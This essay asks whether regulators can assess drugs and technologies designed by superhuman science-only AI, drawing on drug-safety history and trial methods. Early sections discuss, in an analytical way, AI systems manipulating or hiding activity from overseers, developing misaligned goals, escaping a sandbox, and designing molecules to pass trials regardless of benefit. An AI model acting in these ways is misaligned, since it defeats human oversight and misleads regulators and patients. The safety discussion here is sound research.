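# Whether regulators and the public can evaluate technologies designed by superhuman AI science systems

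## The question and the argument behind it

Before a new drug or a new type of reactor reaches the public, an official body usually has to decide whether it is safe enough and on what terms people may use it. These officials can consult specialists who understand all or much of the underlying science. AI systems that surpass human scientists may change that. Suppose a company asks a drug agency to approve a molecule that an AI system designed. Patients who took the drug in trials got better. The application includes a theory of why the drug works, but no pharmacologist inside or outside the agency can follow it. The agency still has to decide whether to approve the drug and which patients should avoid it, and it has to tell the public something true about the drug.

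The problem matters most for one idea in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some researchers have considered building a science-only AI, a system that is superhuman at science and engineering but knows very little about people. Humans would still write rules, set standards and explain new products to the public, perhaps with help from an explaining assistant, a second, weaker AI that does deal with people. The plan works only if humans with that sort of help can judge what the stronger system designs.

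### The science-only proposal

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this idea "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internals to work out what it is computing, to make sure that its computations concern only those problems. This would improve safety because a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be far worse at tricking the people who supervise it.

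Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, had already made the case for AI systems that do not model what people value, think and do. A good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier for a system to break into secure systems, hide activity from overseers and manipulate them. Without such models, builders' mistakes could also do less damage. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's objective, it is better that the objective concerned puzzles than human preferences. They add that human approval of a design is better evidence of its quality when the designer knew nothing about winning approval. Their argument does not rule out detailed knowledge of the human body, which a system that designs drugs needs. They acknowledge that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people who set them.

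Hubinger himself thought that the best possible systems of this type would probably still develop goals at odds with human interests, and that a model confined to its sandbox might create other models that think beyond it. He was also unsure how useful such a system would be. Confining it to science could severely limit its uses, but a solution to protein folding or a working nanotechnology might be worth more than anything other forms of advanced AI could offer. He worried more that a science-only AI could leave the world with technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build, and with no better idea of how to control it. Such a system cannot help anyone make other AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on never thinking about humans.

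Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a stronger argument about usefulness. People want only a few of the enormous number of things a powerful system could do, and the system needs information about their preferences to pick those out. Shah measures this information in bits, each of which halves the range of behaviours still open. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, but such systems would understand people very well, which the proposal rules out. A system without this information will be limited in how useful it can become. Developers could therefore accept that limit only in special circumstances, such as firm global coordination or one group's large lead over everyone else.

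Shah accepts that AI can do science without modelling people. He has named AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an example, and he favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he doubts whether a whole plan for safe AI can rest on such systems.

In the drug example, a science-only AI might find a molecule that blocks a given protein without any information about what patients care about. Under the proposal, humans would supply that information by choosing the disease, deciding how much nausea is acceptable in exchange for an extra year of life, and settling who should not take the drug at all. Much of this work would fall to regulators, so how low Shah's ceiling is depends partly on how well they can work with designs they did not make and may not understand.

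### The argument in steps

A pessimist about this division of labour can reason as follows.

1. People will adopt a new technology on a large scale only if someone has written rules and standards for it and assessed its safety.
2. Nobody can do that work without understanding the science behind the technology.
3. The science that a superhuman system produces is beyond what humans can understand unaided.
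4. Only a system nearly as capable as the designer can explain that science to them.
5. A weak explaining assistant is therefore not enough. Either adoption stalls and the science-only AI does little good, or developers build a strong system that deals with people, and the risks that the proposal set out to avoid come back.

Premise 1 has reasonable support, at least in regulated industries. Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, who regard AI as a "normal technology", compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individual people will behave or fare. Most still use simple statistical models that are decades old. The researchers attribute much of the delay to safety, since it is harder to foresee how a complex model will behave in every setting, and they expect adoption to stay slow wherever errors could do serious harm. Their evidence concerns AI models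 that make decisions rather than drugs or materials that an AI designs, though they also treat drug testing as a hard limit on how fast AI can add to knowledge. Someone could challenge premise 1 by pointing to products that need no prior approval, or to a country that licenses what others refuse.

Premise 2 is easier to attack, because medicine has long used treatments it can't fully explain. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and that they still use lithium without one. If trials and records of use can replace theory, the rest of the argument hardly matters.

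The premise still has some merit. The Knight Institute paper describes a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it partly inferred the diagnosis from the treatment. The test scores hid this flaw, but anyone who had examined how the tool reached its answers might have caught it. However, the tool's record in hospitals was enough to reveal the failure, without any theory of sepsis.

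Jeannot (2026) defends premise 3 in *The Industrialization of Research*. He compares future scientific theories to chess engines' moves. Grandmasters trust these moves because the engines win, but cannot always explain why a move is good. Similarly, scientific theories could predict experiments accurately without scientists being able to argue about them, extend them or tell where they break down. The obvious reply is that understanding a theory is much easier than finding it. Students learn in a term what took earlier scientists decades to work out. For premise 3 to hold, humans must be unable to understand the science even with the finished theory and time to study it, and nobody has shown that this will be true of superhuman science.

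Premise 4 has a similar gap. Jeannot fears that people may come to need AI "not only to generate theories, but to explain them". Even if he is right, the AI that explains a design need not be roughly as capable as the one that produced it. Teachers explain theorems they could never have discovered. It is less clear how far this applies to an assistant explaining a design well beyond its own ability, and an assistant that misunderstands the design could mislead a regulator without intending to.

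One can also accept all four premises but dispute how bad the second outcome in step 5 would be. Shah leans this way. He expects that overseers can keep a system that knows about people from manipulating them if they oversee its reasoning as it learns, as well as its results. Scott Garrabrant, who debated the point with him, is much more pessimistic. He doubts that overseers could tell a system that honestly models its supervisors from one that is trying to manipulate them. If Shah is right, the explaining assistant can be as strong as it needs to be, but there is also less reason to build a science-only AI.

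### What "understanding" can mean

The argument depends heavily on the word "understand," which can mean several things. A person may understand what a drug does, including its good and bad effects, and at which doses and in which patients they occur. Understanding why it works goes further and requires being able to trace the process in the body that produces those effects. A person may also understand how the designers found the drug, but that tells a doctor little about the drug itself.

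Premise 2 is most convincing if "understanding" a product means knowing its effects, since an agency plainly cannot license a drug if it has no idea what the drug does to patients. Premise 3 is most convincing if the word means knowing what causes those effects, because people could find a superhuman AI's theory impossible to follow even when they can see that patients recover. If "understanding" changes its meaning between the two premises, the conclusion does not follow. To repair the argument, a defender has to show that regulators need to know why a product works. The best reason to think so is that trials cover only the conditions that someone thought to test. Knowing the mechanism lets people predict what happens under other conditions, such as when a patient takes two drugs that no trial has tested together.

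Regulators currently seem to care least about how a drug was found. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on the use of AI in evidence for its decisions. The guidance covers only uses that affect those decisions and, as Singh (2026) notes in *AI in drug discovery*, excludes AI in early drug discovery. Excluding it is sensible as long as the search for a drug had no bearing on the tests. It would be less sensible if an AI system had searched for molecules likely to pass trials, whether or not they help patients.

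Heidari and Mohseni distinguish between verified and understood findings. A finding is verified when someone has checked it by methods the scientific community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof-checker. A verified finding is also understood when members of that community can explain, defend and contest it. They divide understanding into comprehension (people can explain the claim, its assumptions and its limits), critical assessment (they can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (they keep the skills to carry on without one particular AI system). They think heavy reliance on AI weakens critical assessment and capability retention more readily than comprehension.

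Their scheme lets people use verified results before anyone understands them. A treatment that has passed clinical trials, for example, may go into use while the scientific record lists it as verified but not yet understood. People who report an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds, and anyone whose argument relies on an unexplained finding should say so. Researchers would first try to explain the findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, and those that many other findings depend on.

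Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that when a society uses something nobody understands, it loses some of its ability to foresee and correct the consequences. They also argue that a check on an AI system's reliability must not depend entirely on the systems being tested, so for now it requires human understanding. But their rules cover the scientific record, not which technologies a society may use, so a drug agency still has to decide for itself when a verified result is good enough.

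### What a regulator does

A regulator's work has a rough order, though the stages overlap. Officials first decide which hazards to look for and how small the first trials of the product must be. They set what the maker must test and what counts as a pass, and plan how to detect harms that will appear only after release. For a new type of technology, they or a separate standards body also write the standards that later products of that type must meet. Officials then review the maker's evidence. In some industries it comes as a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough for a stated use. They grant permission, refuse it or attach conditions, and must explain the decision to the public.

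For drugs, most of the evidence comes from trials in people. The stages are set out in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which takes its figures from the FDA:

| Stage | People | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | about 70% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | about 33% |
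| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | about 25% to 30% |

The company then files an application, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. At these rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Presumably most of the drugs that failed also had a plausible theory of why they should work, so a theory that pharmacologists can follow has never given much assurance that a drug will work.

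The applicant normally carries the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and that it works, and gaps in the evidence count against the company. The agency can refuse the drug without showing that it is dangerous. Dietary supplements in the US are one exception. Firms can generally sell them without prior approval, and the FDA has to show that one is unsafe.

Where the usual rule applies, premise 2 matters somewhat less, because the agency's staff don't have to master the science from scratch. They have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and they can reject an application that makes no sense to them. The rule helps less if the company's own scientists can't follow the theory either, because an agency that asks for an explanation will then get only whatever the company's AI system writes. The agency also still has to judge for itself how much evidence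 is enough.

### How near the imagined case is

Mathematics has already reached this point, or very nearly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the check, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct "but we just don't know what the proof is".

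Claude's account of the argument in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to release it. He conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out (quoted in Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, 2026). In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, the result is verified but not yet understood. AI has also helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that settle such problems or make substantial progress on them.

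The Riemann proof poses a problem for premise 4. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean checks proofs with a small piece of code that applies fixed logical rules, and programmers have written this code independently in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. A checker with none of Claude's ability can therefore certify Claude's proof. But it cannot explain the proof, and people must still confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis.

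The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. In October, OpenAI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found that this proof used many ideas people had already toyed with. He thinks Claude's proof has "completely different ingredients", which may take months or years to sort out. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If his proof is correct, humans may learn why the hypothesis is true before anyone understands Claude's proof.

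Drugs, materials and reactors have no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify that a molecule will not damage the liver, so results in these fields have to be verified through trials, which take years. It is also uncertain how far the ability behind the mathematical results extends beyond mathematics and coding.

No AI-assisted drug now in the news fits the imagined case. AIAIAI.FYI reported that by October 2026 no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, but people disagree about which drugs count. In September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a cancer drug from a platform that relies partly on machine learning (Heffernan, 2026, *AI is finding drugs faster*). Rentosertib, a lung drug, comes closer to the imagined case because its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial took a dose in September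 2026, and the trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). But a pharmacologist can easily follow the theory behind the drug. It blocks a protein called TNIK (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026), and the trial will show whether blocking that protein helps.

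## Choosing which hazards to look for and how small to start

People can learn from a trial only what they set it up to measure. Before the first volunteer takes a new drug, somebody has to decide which harms to look for and how much of the drug to give. There is no data from people yet, so these two decisions seem to depend on theory more than any other part of a regulator's work. Some of the worst failures in drug and chemical safety began at this stage, and researchers have since worked out in some detail what the people involved did not know.

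### Harms that nobody looked for

In October 1957 the German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sleeping pill. Its researchers had made the compound while looking for a new antibiotic. It showed no effect on bacteria, but *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) reports that it put about 60% of treated patients to sleep and that mice and rats tolerated very high doses. Pregnant women also took it for nausea. By the time it left the market in the early 1960s, doctors had reported more than 10,000 babies with birth defects, according to *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*, a study of the protein thalidomide attaches to.

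The rodent tests of thalidomide were sound for what they measured, but nobody had tested what the drug did to an unborn child. Looking for that harm would not have been enough either, because the result depends on the species. Mice do not develop the typical defects even at 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight, while 0.5 mg per kilogram can cause them in humans, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*. Rabbits, chickens and zebrafish are all sensitive. A company would therefore have cleared the drug after testing it on pregnant mice but probably stopped it after testing it on pregnant rabbits, without needing a theory of how it worked in either case.

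That theory arrived decades later. In 2010 Hiroshi Handa and colleagues found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, part of the machinery that cells use to destroy unwanted proteins. In 2018 other researchers found that the drug makes cells destroy SALL4, a protein that Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape think could link the drug to the limb defects. Mouse and rat cereblon differs from the human protein at two points that interfere with this process. *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* gives this as the reason rodents escape harm.

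Soon after the ban, before the harm had been explained, doctors began using thalidomide against a complication of leprosy. It later became one of the main drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The officials who allowed it back needed to know that it harms unborn children, so that they could keep it away from pregnant women, but they did not need to know about cereblon. Their controls have not worked perfectly. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, mentions a new generation of affected children in Brazil. But these were failures to control who gets the drug, and a better theory would not obviously have prevented them.

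Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder case, because no animal test would have revealed that they deplete the ozone layer. Schummer (2020) tells their history in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. In the 1930s chemists at General Motors began to produce these simple molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine on a large scale for refrigerators. Earlier coolants could burn, explode or poison people when they leaked, but CFCs did not. By 1974 manufacturers were making more than 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air all the way to the Antarctic, but he was using them to trace how air moves and saw no threat in them.

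In late 1973 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, set out to learn where the gas ends up. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for 40 to 150 years and drift slowly up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which reacts with ozone (O₃), the gas that shields life on land from that same light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

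ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can go on destroying ozone for years. Molina and Rowland worked this out in only four months without running any experiments, because other scientists had already published all the data they needed. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, ten years before measurements confirmed that ozone was declining worldwide.

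Chemists understood CFCs as well as almost any product. Schummer thinks this was part of the trouble. Many chemists assumed that a molecule's structure was all they needed to know about it, and the structures of CFCs were simple and familiar. It did not occur to them that destroying ozone could be a property of a chemical. The useful knowledge was about the upper atmosphere, and two people with no particular background in meteorology put it together from the library. This counts against premise 2 of the pessimist's argument, at least if "the science behind the technology" means the science used to make it.

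The same history shows that data help little when people don't know what to expect. Molina and Rowland had knowingly left out reactions on the surface of particles because nobody knew enough about them. Those reactions turned out to drive the severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. A British team measured that loss from the ground and reported it in 1985. A NASA satellite had been recording the low ozone values for years, but the scientists in charge seem to have taken them for measurement errors.

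*Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency report, distinguishes scientific uncertainty from ignorance and gives ozone holes as an example of a surprise caused by ignorance. Officials can order a test when they know what they are uncertain about, but not when they don't know there is a question. The report's case studies include harms that nobody could have foreseen, but also many that happened after people ignored warnings, so better theory would have helped in only some cases.

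### Screening new chemicals by resemblance

Chemical agencies have to judge far more substances than anyone can test fully. In the United States, a firm may notify the Environmental Protection Agency of a new industrial chemical without having run any toxicity tests on it. Officials therefore rely heavily on comparisons with chemicals that have been tested. In a method called read-across, they assume that a new chemical will behave much like tested ones with a similar structure. They also use structure-activity models, which estimate a property of a molecule from its features, using a statistical relationship fitted to tested chemicals. For many simple organic chemicals, for example, the more readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water, the less of it is needed to kill a fish. A model can therefore estimate the lethal concentration of a new chemical of this kind from its relative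 solubility in fat and water.

Nobody has to know exactly how the chemical kills the fish. The principles for such models set by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require an explanation of the mechanism only if one is possible. They always require a defined domain, meaning a statement of the kinds of molecule the model covers. A model will still produce a number for a molecule outside its domain, but there are no grounds to trust that number. A material unlike anything known is outside every model's domain and has no similar materials that have been tested. The agency then has to test the material itself and choose which tests to run without the usual hints from similar materials.

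A molecule's close chemical relatives can also be a misleading guide to its toxicity. Fialuridine, an antiviral drug, is toxic to human liver cells at about 5 micromoles per litre. Its diastereoisomer, a molecule with the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement, had not reached that level of toxicity at 100 micromoles per litre, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*.

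This kind of screening would have missed the danger of CFCs for another reason. CFCs are similar enough to other small molecules for a toxicity model to cover them, and the model would have correctly predicted that they are fairly harmless to breathe. No model for ozone loss existed because nobody had listed it as a hazard. Once it was listed, chemists could estimate it for any similar gas. Agencies added most of the hazards on their lists this way, after the first product had caused harm or nearly done so.

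Agencies can rely less on the list of hazards by looking for traits that would make any unknown harm worse. European law treats chemicals that are very persistent and build up strongly in living things as a serious concern, even if nobody has shown what damage they do. A similar rule for gases that persist in the air would have flagged CFCs by the early 1970s, but officials still would not have known what harm to expect. Applied literally, the rule would also have flagged argon, a harmless gas that makes up nearly 1% of the air.

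### Two ways to set a first dose

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a research unit in London received an antibody called TGN1412. The company TeGenero had developed it to treat autoimmune disease by stimulating regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received his infusion at eight in the morning and the sixth at nine, symptoms began within one to two hours, and by midnight all six needed intensive care. Their immune cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins these cells use to signal to each other. All six men survived.

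Jennifer Sims of AstraZeneca, who sat on an industry taskforce set up after the trial, compared two ways of choosing the dose. Her slides, *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*, contain the following figures:

| Step | Dose (mg per kg of body weight) |
| --- | --- |
| Highest dose with no adverse effect in monkeys | 50 |
| Equivalent dose in humans | 16 |
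| Human equivalent divided by the customary 10 | 1.6 |
| Human equivalent divided by 160 (the dose given) | 0.1 |
| Dose expected to occupy about 10% of the drug's targets in humans | 0.001 |

The first four rows follow the older method, which sets the first human dose by looking for harm in animals. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does an animal no visible harm, convert it to a human dose (usually by body surface area) and divide the result by at least ten. TeGenero divided by 160, which was cautious by this method's standards.

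The last row starts from the smallest dose that ought to do anything at all in a person. TGN1412 acts on CD28, a receptor on the surface of T cells. At 0.1 mg/kg a man of 70 kg receives 7 mg, which in 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. The antibody occupies half of the receptors at 1.88 nanomoles per litre, a figure known as its dissociation constant. The share it occupies at a concentration *C* is roughly

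*C* / (*C* + 1.88)

which comes to about 90% at the dose the men received. At a hundredth of that dose it is about 9%. Sims's point is that 90% may be a suitable place to start with a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 switches CD28 on, and a drug of that sort may have a large effect while occupying only a few receptors. She also used a published experiment from 2003, in which the mouse antibody that TGN1412 came from made human T cells multiply in a dish. That result pointed to a starting dose of about 0.003 mg/kg. Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, put the right dose lower still, at a two-hundredth of what the men received, on the basis of cell cultures that researchers developed after the accident.

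A later trial supports the lower figures. Investigators gave volunteers the same antibody, now called TAB08, at between a thousandth and a fourteenth of the 2006 dose. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* (Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues, 2018) reports that the volunteers had no adverse effects and that their blood showed a rise in a protein characteristic of regulatory T cells, as TeGenero had hoped. In cell cultures, concentrations like those of 2006 produced the maximum release of inflammatory cytokines.

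Researchers took about six years to establish why the earlier tests had missed the danger. Unlike human T cells, macaque T cells lose CD28 as they mature into effector memory cells, the type that released the cytokines in the volunteers. Monkeys had looked like an excellent choice because human and macaque CD28 have the same sequence and bind the antibody equally well. Laboratory rodents have few effector memory cells because they live in clean rooms and meet few infections. Human blood cells in an ordinary culture did not react either, because T cells lose some of their readiness to respond when they leave the tissues and circulate. Later experiments, reviewed by Emens and colleagues, showed that packing the cells tightly together in the dish restores this readiness.

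TeGenero did have a theory that immunologists could follow. Based on experiments in rodents, the company expected the antibody to act selectively on regulatory T cells. The Royal Statistical Society found this claim surprising, because most T cells carry CD28, and suggested that the failure to investigate it properly may have been the root cause of the disaster. It also criticised TeGenero for repeatedly treating the absence of an effect in early tests as a reason to proceed. Regulators can therefore understand a product's theory and still be misled by it.

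The European Medicines Agency now asks companies to justify their choice of test animal. Its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) warns that a close match between the animal and human versions of a drug's target does not mean the effects will be comparable. The guideline also lists gaps in knowledge about how a drug works as a source of uncertainty, and the agency expects companies to explain how they will handle them. So the rules do not forbid a first human trial of a drug with an unknown mechanism, but they call for more caution.

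Basing the starting dose on a drug's expected effect can also go wrong. ERY974 is a cancer antibody that binds to a T cell with one arm and a tumour cell with the other. In *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*, Komatsu, Kayukawa and colleagues (2022) calculated the concentration at which it would occupy 10% of its targets. This was about 300 times the concentration that killed cancer cells in a dish for the tumour target, and about 40,000 times for the T-cell target. The same calculation would have protected the TGN1412 volunteers, but it could have led to a dangerously high starting dose of ERY974. The researchers instead tried several tests on human cells and used the most sensitive one, which gave a starting dose of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram. The older method, applied to monkeys that do react to this drug, gave 3.2, and they began at 3.0.

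That second approach needs less theory, because researchers can search for the most sensitive test by trial and error. The tests they try still have to include the right kind of cell in the right condition, which the tests of TGN1412 failed to do.

### A harm that came late

In 1993, 15 patients began a planned six-month course of fialuridine, a drug meant to treat hepatitis B. Peltz and Glenn report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that during the first eight weeks the drug clearly acted against the virus and caused few side effects. By week 13 the doctors had stopped the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

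Fialuridine had shown no sign of liver injury in mice, rats, dogs or monkeys at up to 1,000 times the human dose, and four earlier, shorter trials in people had found no toxicity. In the 1993 trial, the five patients who took the drug for less than four weeks, and no more than 200 mg in total, were also unharmed. Fialuridine damages mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and the damage takes weeks to build up. Some evidence suggests that a transport protein lets the drug into human mitochondria, and that mouse mitochondria lack this protein.

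A very small first dose would not have revealed any of this. Doctors have since used fialuridine as a tracer for medical scans, in single doses about 300,000 times smaller than one they judged to have no effect, and their patients were fine. Longer animal tests might have revealed the danger. After the trial, researchers gave the drug to woodchucks infected with a hepatitis virus, and *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the animals lost weight and showed mitochondrial injury from the twelfth week onwards. Researchers could run that experiment without knowing about the transport protein, as long as they chose woodchucks and continued for three months.

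### How far caution can replace theory

A regulator faced with a molecule that nobody understands could order a very broad set of tests without trying to guess what might go wrong, then allow a tiny first dose and slow increases after that. The four cases give a rough idea of how well this would work.

| Case | Broad testing without a theory | Tiny first dose, slow increases |
| --- | --- | --- |
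| Thalidomide | Works if it includes pregnant rabbits, fails if it relies on mice and rats | Fails unless the volunteers are pregnant |
| CFCs | Fails, since no test measured effects on ozone | Fails, since the harm depends on the amount released worldwide |
| TGN1412 | Failed with the tests used before the trial | Very probably works |
| Fialuridine | Works with human liver cells or a long study in woodchucks | Fails unless volunteers take each dose for months |

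The table slightly overstates what broad testing can catch, because it is easy to name the right test afterwards. Mice with human liver cells reveal the toxicity of fialuridine, and mice with human immune cells react to TGN1412, but researchers got both results after the accidents, when they already knew which harm to look for. Broad testing also produces false alarms. If an agency ran 100 tests and each wrongly flagged a harmless drug one time in 20, such a drug would fail five of them on average. Somebody would have to decide which results to take seriously, and that takes some idea of what they mean. TeGenero's monkeys showed a moderate rise in several cytokines, according to Attarwala, but they did not fall ill, and the company went ahead.

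Small doses are much better suited to a harm like TGN1412's, which is fast and depends on the dose. If the investigators had also treated one man and waited a day before treating the others, they would have had one casualty instead of six, even without a better theory of the drug. But starting low only postpones the point at which the dose is large enough to act. Sims points out that the effect of some drugs rises gradually with the dose, while others behave more like a switch. Investigators who don't know which kind they have must raise the dose in small steps all the way up. Tiny doses are also hard to deliver accurately. The European Medicines Agency warns that some of the drug may stick to the walls of the container or the tubing.

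The time added by starting small varies a great deal. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* cites a review of 59 approved cancer drugs. Investigators typically needed four increases to get from the first dose to the recommended or highest tolerable one, but 29% of the trials needed six or more. Drugs that were the first of their kind needed no more increases than the others, which is mildly encouraging for unfamiliar designs. However, the review covered only approved small-molecule drugs with known targets.

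The cancer antibody cibisatamab shows how much a very low starting dose can slow a trial. Its developers could not use ordinary animal tests, because the antibody does not recognise the monkey version of its target and rodents have no version at all. They worked from human cells and began at 0.052 mg, and later patients received 600 mg or more (*CEA-CD3 bispecific antibody cibisatamab with or without atezolizumab* describes the trial). Doubling the dose each time would take 14 steps to cover that range. That would last a little over a year at one month per step, or three and a half years at 13 weeks per step, which is roughly how long fialuridine's harm took to become obvious. In a cancer trial, much of this burden falls on the patients who get the early doses, since they are unlikely to benefit.

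Waiting 13 weeks would not be a safe general rule either. That is long enough to detect the harm from fialuridine but far too short to detect a slow cancer. How long to wait and whom to include both depend partly on the mechanism of harm. Some of these harms can only be found by monitoring after release. Environmental harms are even harder to detect, because a small trial hardly tests for them. A few kilograms of CFCs would have had no measurable effect on the ozone layer, however long anyone watched.

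### Knowing the body instead of the drug

Caution can therefore replace a good deal of theory for harms that are quick and depend on the dose, but much less for other harms. The knowledge still needed is mostly about the thing at risk. In 2006, it would have greatly helped a toxicologist to know that human effector memory T cells keep their CD28 while macaque ones lose it. Learning how TeGenero came up with its antibody would not have helped.

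This supports the division of labour in the science-only proposal. Human biologists could work out what a molecule acts on in the body even if they knew little about why an AI system chose it. They can measure how tightly it binds to a receptor, count the receptors on a cell, and see whether the cell becomes more or less active. From those measurements they can calculate a first dose, much as Sims did. An assistant could help them without being able to invent the drug, though it would need a thorough knowledge of existing biology and the ability to combine published results as painstakingly as Molina and Rowland did.

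Knowledge of the body cannot substitute for understanding the new science when a product works through biology that nobody has described, because that biology is part of the new science. No scientist in 1957 could have calculated the risk from thalidomide's effect on cereblon, because cereblon's role was unknown. A superhuman designer might well rely on such undiscovered processes, since that is one way it could find drugs that humans have missed. Regulators would then have to rely on tests in several species and very slow increases in dose, and accept that they might be testing the wrong species.

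Officials could also ask the AI that designed a molecule to list the ways it might do harm and suggest a test for each, since a science-only AI may know human physiology in detail. People can often run a test without understanding the reason for it. If such a system had told TeGenero in 2005 to pack human blood cells tightly together for two days before adding the antibody, a laboratory could have done so within a week or two and seen the reaction. But officials can't check what the list leaves out. A second system that had no part in the design could draw up its own list, which would help as long as the two systems didn't overlook the same hazards.

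How much of this risk is tolerable depends on whether people can stop the harm once they notice it. The doctors in the fialuridine trial could stop giving the drug, although Attarwala reports that some patients fell ill after treatment ended. Nobody can recall a gas from the atmosphere, and although governments agreed to phase out CFCs in 1987, Schummer cites estimates that the ozone layer will recover only by the end of this century. An agency therefore has a much stronger reason to insist on an explanation before industry releases tonnes of a new gas or persistent material than before six volunteers take a thousandth of a drug's expected dose.

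## Testing a product without knowing why it works

Once volunteers have tolerated the first doses of a drug, investigators can test whether it works. This takes much less theory than choosing which hazards to test for. A well-run trial can establish that a drug helps patients even if nobody knows why, so premise 2 of the pessimist's argument is weakest here.

### How a trial does without a theory

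Suppose an agency wants to know whether a pill slows a lung disease, but nobody knows how the pill works. The pill's effect on a patient is the difference between their lung capacity after a year on the pill and what it would have been after a year without it. Nobody can observe both, so investigators compare groups of patients instead.

If doctors decided who takes the pill, they might favour patients who seemed strong enough to cope with it, and those patients would have done better anyway. Investigators therefore assign patients at random, so assignment doesn't depend on age, genes, severity or anything else about a patient, including things no scientist has discovered yet. Some differences between the groups will remain by chance, but none of them systematically favours the pill. The difference between the two groups' average results is then an unbiased estimate of the pill's average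 effect.

Investigators can also work out how large a difference chance could produce, because they assigned the treatment at random. Suppose five of ten patients are picked at random to get a pill. If the pill does nothing, each patient would have had the same result in either group. There are 252 equally likely ways to pick five patients out of ten, so the chance that the five on the pill are the five who do best is 1 in 252. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed this reasoning in the 1920s and 1930s, largely for farm experiments, but it also applies to drug trials.

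The control group shows what would have happened without the treatment. People tend to join a trial when their illness is at its worst, and many then improve whatever they take. Heffernan reports that Recursion, a company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped a candidate called REC-994 in 2025 because patients' long-term results looked no different from the natural course of their disease.

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, and blinding helps keep them alike. Patients who know they are taking the new drug may report feeling better, and doctors who know it may give them extra care or interpret their scans more favourably. If the control group takes an identical-looking placebo and neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which, these influences affect both groups equally. Blinding sometimes fails, for instance when a side effect reveals who is taking the drug.

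This reasoning doesn't depend on the drug's chemistry. But it gives only the average effect in the people who took part, and an average gain can hide a large benefit for some patients and harm to others. It also holds only if few patients drop out, or at least if they don't drop out because of the drug.

### Medicines that nobody can fully explain

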